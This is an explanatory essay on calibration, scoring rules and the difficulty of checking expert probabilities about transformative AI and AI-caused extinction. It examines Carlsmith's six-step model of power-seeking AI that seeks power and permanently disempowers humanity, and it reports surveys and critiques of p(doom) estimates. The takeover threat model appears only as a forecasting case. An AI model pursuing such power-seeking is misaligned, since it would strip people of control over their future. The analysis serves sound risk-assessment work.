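# Calibration of expert judgement on uncertain predictions about transformative AI

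## What calibration means and why forecasts about transformative AI are hard to check

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives 70% to many events and about 70% of them occur, her 70% forecasts are well calibrated. Much of the method for measuring calibration comes from meteorology, where forecasters make many predictions and soon learn how each one turned out. Journalists, officials and researchers now also ask experts for probabilities about transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Their questions include when such AI will arrive and whether it will kill everyone.

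In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. If people survive the decade, that will be little evidence against a forecast of 10%, which also gave survival a 90% chance. If AI does kill everyone, that would not strictly refute even a forecast of 1%, since events with a 1% chance sometimes happen, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. Any probability other than 0 or 1 is compatible with both outcomes, so the usual tests of calibration use many forecasts together.

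### Calibration and resolution

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes calibration as a joint property of forecasts and the events that follow them. To measure a forecaster's calibration, one takes the resolved questions (those whose outcome is now known) on which she said 70% and counts how many of the events occurred, then repeats this for her 60% forecasts, her 90% forecasts and so on.

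The most common fault found through such counts is overconfidence, which means giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or ranges too narrow, for the forecaster's actual accuracy. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) gives a clear laboratory example. Three hundred novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each cell was cancerous. At the start, nearly half of their answers were at or below 10%, or at or above 90%. But when the experimenters scored only which side of 50% each answer fell on, the novices were right about 70% of the time.

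Good calibration is easy to achieve, however, if the forecasts don't have to be useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning will be almost perfectly calibrated but will never help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. She lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently. Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, treat calibration and resolution as independent qualities and note that only poor calibration can be corrected afterwards. A statistician who finds that a forecaster's 90% means 75% can read every future "90%" as 75%, but can't use the forecasts to tell rainy days from dry ones if the forecaster gave them all the same number.

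The blood-cell experiment shows that people's calibration can improve without a clear gain in their ability to tell cases apart. One group practised alongside an image classifier whose stated probabilities were cautious for its accuracy. When tested later without the classifier, this group had cut its calibration error from 0.063 to 0.041 (zero is perfect), mostly by giving fewer extreme answers. Its ability to tell cancerous cells from healthy ones showed no clear gain over that of the other groups.

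That kind of correction needs a record of resolved questions. No such record exists for human extinction, so no one can work out what an expert's "10%" usually means on that question.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a grade. The best-known rule comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He was worried about gaming. Under many of the grading schemes then in use, a forecaster could do better by studying the scheme than by studying the weather, and would end up announcing something other than what she expected. For questions with a yes-or-no answer, the modern form of his score is

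Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 means total certainty in the wrong answer every time. Always saying 50% earns 0.25. (Brier's original formula added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its values run from 0 to 2 and are double those used here.)

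The main alternative, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithmic score:

Logarithmic score = (1/N) × Σ ln(qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened on question i. The values are negative, and closer to zero is better.

Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what she believes. For the Brier score, suppose she believes the chance of rain is b and announces p. Her expected penalty is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which equals (p − b)² + b(1 − b). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals b.

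Some scoring rules that seem natural reward forecasters for exaggerating. One such rule pays a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes an event is 70% likely and says 70%, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she says 100%, it rises to 0.70.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that proper scoring rules became a general approach to assessing forecasts in the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology. These rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, but they don't seem to teach calibration by themselves. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier studies in which neither proper scoring nor simply learning the outcomes improved people's calibration.

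The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they treat tail risks, which are very unlikely outcomes with very large consequences. Suppose one person gives an event a chance of one in a thousand, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.999998, but their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −13.8. Anyone who cares about the difference between such small probabilities therefore has reason to prefer the logarithmic score, provided there are outcomes to score.

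### A worked example

A hypothetical forecaster gave probabilities for 100 events whose outcomes are now known. She gave 60 of them a 90% chance, and 45 happened, or 75%. She gave the other 40 a 60% chance, and 24 happened, or exactly 60%. In total, 69 of the 100 events happened.

In the 90% group, each of the 45 successes adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 15 failures adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 12.6. In the 60% group, each of the 24 successes adds 0.16 and each of the 16 failures adds 0.36, for a total of 9.6. Her Brier score is the sum of the two totals, 22.2, divided by the 100 forecasts, which is 0.222. The table compares this score with two alternatives that were open to her.

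| What she states | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (nearer zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as she did | 0.222 | −0.662 |
| 69% on every question | 0.214 | −0.619 |
| 75% in place of 90%, and 60% as before | 0.209 | −0.607 |

She would have scored better by forecasting the overall frequency, 69%, all hundred times. The events she called more likely did happen more often, so her forecasts contain information that a flat 69% lacks, but her overconfidence hurt her score more than that information helped it.

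The size of each effect can be read off the Brier column. As *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains, calibration error is the gap between the score of the forecasts as issued and the score of the same forecasts after recalibration, here 0.222 − 0.2085, or 0.0135. Resolution is the gap between the recalibrated forecasts and the flat base rate, here 0.2139 − 0.2085, or 0.0054. (The extra decimals matter because the differences are small.)

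If her 90% forecasts had been well calibrated, she would have been right about 54 times out of sixty, give or take two or three. She was right only 45 times, which is much too few to put down to bad luck. Ten such forecasts would be far weaker evidence, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets seven or fewer right out of ten about 7% of the time. Estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more trials, according to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*.

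Scores also depend on the choice of questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. If only one in a hundred of the listed events happens, a person who says 1% every time would get a Brier score of about 0.01 without any insight and look far better than a skilled forecaster working on hard questions.

### Why forecasts about transformative AI resist the test

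The first obstacle to checking these forecasts is that transformative AI will arrive only once, if at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, begins its account of the calibration problem with this obstacle. The report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. No forecast of AGI's arrival has resolved, so nobody has a track record on it.

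Asking more people does not help much, because a thousand experts forecasting one event still provide only one outcome to check against. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may well be similar. An expert's record on other questions is some evidence of how well calibrated she is, but a person who is well calibrated on next year's test scores can be badly calibrated on the arrival of human-level AI.

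Long time horizons make calibration even harder to check. Brier tried out his score on Weather Bureau forecasters who were predicting rain over six-hour periods. At four forecasts a day, a forecaster would have a hundred resolved questions in 25 days, while someone making one ten-year forecast at a time would need a thousand years. Even a single result that arrives in 2036 would come too late to help a government decide what to do in 2026.

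The wording of the questions is another difficulty. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence, where machines outperform humans at every task, was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. A casual reader might call both outcomes "AI that can do everything", but their median dates are 69 years apart.

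Some researchers doubt that there is a single threshold to predict, because AI systems can be expert at coding and still fail at elementary physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues partly agree. They say a definition that requires human-expert performance on *all* tasks stays coherent however uneven progress is, but a system that beats humans in 80% of domains might be very close to that threshold or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% contains.

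Hubinger's forecast has a very clear outcome ("all humans") and a definite period (a decade). His probability of "more than 10%" is vaguer because it covers both 11% and 60%, and a scoring rule needs one number.

Even a precisely worded extinction forecast cannot be scored if it comes true, because nobody would be left to score it. Scoring therefore does not reward honest forecasts. Whenever a scorer exists, the outcome is "no extinction", so the forecast with the best score is always 0%, whatever the forecaster believes. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, a blog post replying to Hubinger, the software engineer Gold (2026) objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Both points are true, but they are reasons to doubt confident low estimates as much as confident high ones.

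Last, a forecast about AI can change the outcome, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. If a respected expert puts the risk from AI at 10%, companies may add safeguards and governments may pass laws. If these measures reduce the risk to 1% and nothing terrible happens, the warning will look like a false alarm, even though 10% may have been an accurate estimate of the risk without them. The expert could make the forecast conditional ("10% if development goes on as it is now"), but then it can be checked only if development does go on that way.

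Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues describe how forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed progress up, while pessimism may slow it. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a shared plan for the semiconductor industry. Firms kept to the curve because they expected to fall behind if they didn't, and Gordon Moore himself came to call it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. The forecast's success is therefore weak evidence of Moore's foresight. Likewise, if AI arrives on the date investors had in mind when they paid for the data centres, it will be hard to tell how much foresight went into predicting that date.

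### How little one outcome teaches

Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 1%, and that exactly one of these numbers is right. Ten years pass and humanity survives. The first person had given survival a probability of 0.90 and the second had given it 0.99. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the first person is right, relative to the second, are multiplied by the ratio of those two figures:

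0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91

An observer who began with even odds would now give the first person about a 48% chance of being right and the second about 52%. Few people would change a policy over so small a difference. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten would take about 24 such decades, all equally dangerous and independent of one another. Extinction would have shifted them by the same factor at once, in the first person's favour, but no one would have been alive to observe it.

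The evidence is weak because both probabilities are small. If the two people had said 90% and 10%, survival would have multiplied the odds favouring the first person's forecast over the second's by 0.10/0.90, or one ninth, which would have counted heavily against the first. Survival can therefore test forecasts that doom is nearly certain, but it barely helps distinguish a forecast of 10% from one of 1%.

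People will also learn other things during the decade, such as how AI systems behave as they grow more capable and whether safety methods work. These findings may shift the odds much more than survival alone does. But they bear on the reasons behind the two numbers, and observers can disagree about what they imply in a way they cannot disagree about whether it rained.

### Milestones, arrival dates and risks

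How well a forecast about AI can be checked depends heavily on its subject. Milestone forecasts predict whether a specific, observable achievement will happen by a set date. Sarma and colleagues give the example of whether an AI system will score above 90% by 2025 on MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. Such questions resolve soon, and there can be many of them, so a forecaster can build a track record.

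A forecast of a benchmark score can be correct even though the score may be a poor measure of the general ability people wanted to track. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU when the test appeared in 2020, and by 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. But researchers also found that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options on the test 57% of the time, which raised the suspicion that it had seen the questions in training.

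Arrival-date forecasts give a year, or preferably a probability distribution over many years, for the arrival of something like transformative AI. The continuous ranked probability score grades the whole distribution. It in effect averages Brier scores over every possible cut-off date, and it gives credit for near misses. If the forecast is a single year, the score is the number of years by which it was wrong. The full score can't be calculated until transformative AI has arrived and people agree that it has.

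Partial checks are possible earlier. If one forecaster gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and another gave 10%, its failure to arrive by then would multiply the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56. That is much stronger evidence than the 0.91 above, and it comes sooner. A forecaster whose probability lies mostly after 2050 faces no comparable test for decades unless transformative AI arrives in the meantime. For now, Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions "Low" as a signal, citing the missing track record and the estimates' sensitivity to their assumptions. They rate the general shift towards earlier dates "High". These ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, and a consistent signal can still be wrong about the date.

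Risk forecasts, such as Hubinger's, estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable is nicknamed p(doom). These forecasts are the hardest to check, because they share all the difficulties of forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, and nobody would be left to score them after an extinction.

Splitting a risk forecast into steps makes it a little easier to check. One person might reach a 10% risk of extinction by putting a 50% chance on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arriving within the decade, and a 20% chance on extinction if it does. Another might reach 1% by combining the same 50% with a 2% chance of extinction. The 50% forecast can be partly tested by the end of the decade, but the two people disagree only about the second step. If superintelligence arrives and humanity survives the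 decade, the odds favouring the more worried person's forecast over the other are multiplied by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82.

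## The case for stating a probability even when it cannot be checked

Someone can think her p(doom) is worth stating even if she accepts that nobody will ever score it. People have to act on some view of the risk, and a number makes that view clear. Others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. The argument for stating them is much older than the debate about AI and starts with betting.

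### Beliefs as bets

Nobody can find the probability of human extinction by counting how often it has happened. In *Truth and probability* (1931), the philosopher Frank Ramsey gave probability a meaning that doesn't depend on such counts. He treated a degree of belief as a disposition to act, which an observer can measure by the bets a person would accept. If someone thinks 70 cents is a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, her degree of belief in rain is 70%. Other actions also reveal degrees of belief. Ramsey imagined a traveller at a crossroads who is unsure of the way. The less confident he is in his guess, the further he will walk to ask someone.

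Ramsey also remarked that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could have a "book" made against her, meaning a set of bets on which she loses whatever happens. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who developed the idea in the 1930s, called such beliefs incoherent. The laws, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, are that every probability lies between 0 and 1, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probability that one or other of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. In an example from the same encyclopedia, a person is 51% sure that a statement is true and 51% sure that it is false. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is true and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false, so she spends $1.02 and gets back $1 in either case.

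Forecasters can make the same mistake about AI. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and, on another day, a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if it arrives by 2040, and buys one from her for 20 cents that pays $1 if it arrives by 2050. These trades leave her 10 cents down, and she can't recover the money whenever the AI arrives. If it arrives by 2040, she collects $1 and pays out $1. If it arrives between 2040 and 2050, she only pays out, and if it arrives later, neither ticket pays.

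If an expert's probabilities obey the laws of probability, no set of bets at her odds guarantees her a loss, as John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. But experts can meet this condition and still disagree widely. One can give extinction a probability of 10% and another 0.01%, and as long as each gives survival the remainder, no bookmaker can be sure of winning from either. Ramsey distinguished this "lesser logic" of consistency from a larger logic, which concerns how well beliefs fit the facts. The betting argument therefore gives experts a reason to avoid contradicting themselves, but it doesn't show that their numbers are accurate.

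Even the case for consistency has gaps. A person with incoherent beliefs can decline to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her. She could even guarantee herself a profit by taking the other side of the same bets. So the sure loss is probably best seen as a symptom of inconsistent beliefs. The person in the 51% example has put two different prices on the same dollar, which is a mistake whether or not anyone profits from it.

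A ticket that pays $1 if humans go extinct is worthless to everyone, so even a person who is 10% sure of extinction won't pay 10 cents for it. Her belief has to show in other choices. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $50 billion. Going by expected costs, it is worth buying if the catastrophe has more than a 2% chance of happening. An official who rejects it as poor value is acting as if the chance were below 2%, even if she has never named a figure. But her decision indicates only which side of 2% she is on, so it doesn't follow that she needs a figure as exact as 10%.

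### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely.

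Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers were spread between odds on an attack of about 20 to 80 and 80 to 20. They had all approved the same sentence but disagreed about whether an attack was likely. This was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder how many of the others had the same problem.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that matched words to probabilities. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, resisted, and one of them accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Kent never got the agencies to adopt the table. He also didn't think every forecast should include a probability, and wanted to reserve the bare word "possible" for important events whose likelihood couldn't be estimated from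 the evidence. A critic of p(doom) could therefore accept most of what Kent wrote and call human extinction "possible" without giving a number.

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark reported how 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers understood such phrases. They agreed more than Kent's story might suggest. For "probably", the analysts' most common answer was 75%, and 90% of them were within ten points of it. "Serious possibility" again produced more disagreement, with only 49% of analysts that close to the most common answer. Only one of the 303 respondents thought that no number suited any of the phrases, though Wark suspected that many who disliked the exercise had not replied.

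Even the successful phrases are too coarse for arguments about AI risk. Wark's respondents chose from multiples of ten, and he concluded that "some slight chance" meant anything from 0 to 20%. Kent's "almost certainly not" runs from about 2% to 12%. Much of the dispute about extinction is between people who say 1% and people who say 10%. Wark's phrase covers both figures and Kent's nearly does, so either phrase would hide the disagreement.

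The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, argues that vague language also lets forecasters escape accountability. Nobody attacked Yugoslavia in 1951. Had the board members published their odds, the one who thought an attack 80% likely would have received a Brier penalty of 0.64, and the one who thought it 20% likely a penalty of 0.04. But they had published "serious possibility", so each could say that he had never called an attack certain or, if one had come, that he had warned of it. Tetlock could measure experts' accuracy only because he made them give numbers.

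Even for extinction forecasts, which nobody can score, numbers let others see when an expert has changed her mind, and by how much.

### Probabilities for events that happen once

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, responds to a more basic complaint, that people who give a probability for an unprecedented event are making it up. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, anyone can confirm the 40% chance of drawing a white ball by drawing many balls. A 45% chance that people will land on Mars before 2050 cannot be checked this way, so the number seems to have no basis.

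He argues that percentages express the same kind of judgement as words like "unlikely", but with finer distinctions. Nobody objects when an expert calls a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely" or "very unlikely". But "unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might act differently in each case.

Alexander also denies that a probability has to rest on a lot of knowledge. A person should say 50% for heads whether she knows the coin is fair or suspects it is biased but has no idea which way. The figure expresses how likely she thinks each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence she has can ask.

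Much of Alexander's case rests on forecasters who are good at estimating probabilities. Samotsvety, a team that wins forecasting contests, might put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. No known frequency gives that figure, but Alexander reports that the team's forecasts are well calibrated. An oil trader who relied on them would do better in the long run than one who always added five percentage points. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number a probability, since it works like one in every practical way.

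That is good evidence that a probability for a one-off event can mean something. It gives less support to a p(doom), because people trust Samotsvety's 17% because of its record on many other questions that have since resolved.

Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment, but he thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. People who find that absurd show that they do know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world, or that AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

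The 50% rule is weaker than he suggests, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the possibilities are that humanity flourishes, survives but loses control, or dies out, someone equally ignorant about all three would assign each a probability of one third. His main point still holds, since it requires only that people know something and have to take some position.

Alexander also answers the objection that people quote probabilities instead of reasoning. He compares citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate of the chance of a global AI catastrophe to mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming. In both cases the listener learns that a knowledgeable person found some arguments convincing, and can then read them. The comparison is generous to AI forecasting, because climatologists belong to a mature field whose members have spent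 decades testing one another's work.

### Acting before there is a field of experts

Holden Karnofsky agrees in *AI Timelines* that nobody has built such a field for transformative AI, which he defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Writing in about 2021, he gave it a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He based this on a survey of AI researchers, an estimate of what it would cost to train a model the size of a human brain, and several studies of economic and technological history. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he was then co-chief executive, had produced many of these reports, though outside specialists had reviewed most of them.

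Forecasting transformative AI draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics and history, and no job or degree makes a person expert in all of them. Karnofsky would not leave the forecasts to AI researchers alone, because building advanced systems is a different activity from predicting when they will arrive. He compares relying on AI researchers to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

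Karnofsky worries that the discussion is small and insular, but he thinks it would be a mistake to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus. The world might not have time. In the early months of Covid-19, people could see the case for acting, but the situation did not fit the patterns that institutions were used to. Publishing the claim is also a good way to find out if it is wrong, because critics rarely bother with an idea that nobody takes seriously. And a person who ignores every hypothesis without an expert consensus behind it can never be among the first to act on an important new problem.

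That last argument would also support many false alarms, since people who predict catastrophe seldom have a field of experts behind them either. Karnofsky's safeguard is to look hard for flaws first, and he accepts some risk of self-delusion in order to act in time. Showing that people must act early also doesn't show that they must act on a number, since a government might prefer measures that would help whether the risk is 1% or 20%. The number is most useful to critics, who can attack "more than 10% by 2036" much more easily than "possibly quite soon".

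### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then also at Open Philanthropy, gave a detailed estimate that critics could challenge. He estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. By that he meant a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, which need not involve extinction.

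The systems he had in mind would outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. The last two columns of the table show each of his figures moved by ten points, capped at 100%.

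| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith's figure | Ten points higher | Ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% | 75% | 55% |
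| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| **All six (product)** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** | **1.6%** |

Few people could say with confidence why a step deserves 40% and not 50%. Yet lowering every step by ten points gives an answer of about 2%, and raising every step by ten points gives about 13%. The two steps at 40% matter most, because adding ten points to either multiplies the total by 1.25, while adding ten points to the 80% step multiplies it by only 1.125.

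Carlsmith relied heavily on judgement to reach those two figures. On the difficulty of building safe systems, he thought developers might eliminate many power-seeking tendencies in training and catch other problems in testing, but that some companies would release doubtful systems because they were so useful. On the loss of power, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the disempowerment of everyone.

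He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried his own low and high values, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He still gave figures because he thought they would convey his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. For example, a reader who is certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070 can replace his 65% with 100%, keep the other five figures, and get 7.9%.

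In May 2022 Carlsmith announced that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six steps. Adding about seven percentage points to each would have been enough, so his overall estimate could have doubled without a large change in his view of any one step.

### Whether more steps push the answer down

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple stage fallacy" in arguments of this form. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step tends to lower the combined probability. Someone who gives each step 90% ends up at 35% after ten steps and 12% after twenty, even if every step is actually close to certain.

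Carlsmith discusses this and two related problems. People may not fully imagine what they would believe if the earlier steps had already happened, and so set the later probabilities too low. The conclusion can also come true without one of the steps, for instance if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He therefore regarded the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would have added a percentage point or two.

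He also tried the argument with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. When he restated it in terms of avoiding catastrophe, he got about 95%. He admitted that these checks are weak, since he was used to thinking in six steps and knew what answer to expect. His better reply is that short arguments can lead to the opposite error, because a person who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook how many separate things have to go wrong.

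Alex Bates's survey for *'Dissolving' AI Risk* allows a rough comparison of other people's step-by-step and overall estimates. Bates, a writer with a background in health economics, put an adapted version of Carlsmith's steps to 42 people who follow the subject, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. He asked about the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, assuming AGI is invented, with no deadline. Multiplying the average answers to the separate steps gave 18.7%, while the average direct estimate of the overall risk was 23.2%. Among the self-described experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

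Estimating step by step therefore gave an answer about a fifth lower than asking directly, and about a quarter lower among the experts. The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky warned about, but it is small compared with the differences between people's p(doom) estimates.

### The average estimate and the typical one

Bates had the opposite worry, that a figure like 18.7% makes the risk look too high. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why humans see no sign of aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together, then repeated this 5,000 times.

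About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. The simple mean was perhaps 15%. The geometric mean, which Bates made his headline figure, was about 1.6%. (The geometric mean of eight numbers is the eighth root of their product, so a few very small numbers lower it a lot.)

A smaller example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose there are three steps, and for each of them half of the respondents say 90% and half say 10%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. Picking answers at random gives eight equally likely combinations:

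- one has three high answers and comes to 72.9%
- three have two high answers and come to 8.1% each
- three have one high answer and come to 0.9% each
- one has no high answers and comes to 0.1%

Half of the eight combinations are below 1%, because each low answer sharply reduces the product and no high answer can raise it again. Their geometric mean is 2.7%, but their arithmetic mean is still exactly 12.5%.

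The simple mean is the figure to use for how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the eight combinations are equally likely to be right should regard 12.5 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. Geometric means of probabilities fail Ramsey's test of consistency. In this example they are 2.7% for catastrophe and 82.0% for no catastrophe, which add up to only 84.7%. A person who sold a $1 ticket on each outcome at those prices would collect 84.7 cents and be certain to owe $1.

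Bates concedes that 1.6% may not be the fair betting odds, and says he cares more about the spread of results than about any single figure. He still concludes that the actual risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think, which his own simple mean of about 15% doesn't support.

The method also treats the steps as unrelated, which Bates acknowledges is a serious limitation. It picks answers at random, so it can combine one person's view of the second step with another person's view of the third. But people who are hopeful about one step may well be hopeful about the others. If the same half of the respondents in the small example gave all the high answers, half of the totals would be 72.9% and half 0.1%, and the mean would be 36.5%. Such correlation could also explain part of the gap in his survey between the direct answers and the multiplied ones.

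Bates found a similar pattern when he used the figures of Carlsmith and ten reviewers of Carlsmith's report, so the wide spread did not come only from his questionnaire. Low results also remained common when he merged some steps to leave four.

Bates concludes from this spread that if the risk is probably very low but might be very high, precautions designed for a middling risk could be wrong in either case, and it would be worth spending a lot to find out which case is real. In his model, the most useful thing to learn is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. His argument assumes that the range of opinion among 42 respondents is a fair guide to the range of possible truths, and he considers this assumption its weakest part.

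## The case against basing policy on such probabilities

Bates takes a wide range of opinion to mean that the risk could be tiny or enormous, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it shows that the forecasters are guessing. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not base decisions on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They reposted the essay in autumn 2026, after Hubinger's forecast and others like it had put p(doom) in the news, and wrote in a new introduction that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

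Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a stricter standard than private forecasters. Someone who quotes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people can decline the bet. But a government that bans the open release of AI models burdens people who may reject its view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think the government must be able to justify the policy to those people, which it can't do if the forecaster never justified the probability.

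### Where a probability could come from

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing past cases, relying on a theory, or asking for trust in her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of cases used to estimate a frequency. Choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for a political event such as Greece leaving the euro, which Tetlock has suggested comparing to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps anyone judge the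 main uncertainties, which are whether superintelligence is possible and whether people would lose control of it.

Even plentiful data may not help much in estimating the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses data on terrorism, where researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a regular curve. Titotal extended the curve to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction within 50 years. He advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The curve fits the data over a thousandfold range of death tolls, but reaching the whole population means extending it by another factor of about ten million. A very slight downward bend would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller.

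A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, and Karnofsky drew on an estimate of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation. The assumption also bears only on when such AI might arrive, not on whether people could control it.

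*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online forum post, gives a reason why careful thinkers may not converge on a probability. Two ideal reasoners may both favour simple explanations but describe the world in different concepts. An outcome that is simple to state in one reasoner's concepts may be very complicated in the other's, so they start with different probabilities. For someone who thinks as Yudkowsky does, disaster from an AI with the wrong goals is the simple default. According to the post, the data people are gathering now can't show which set of concepts is better.

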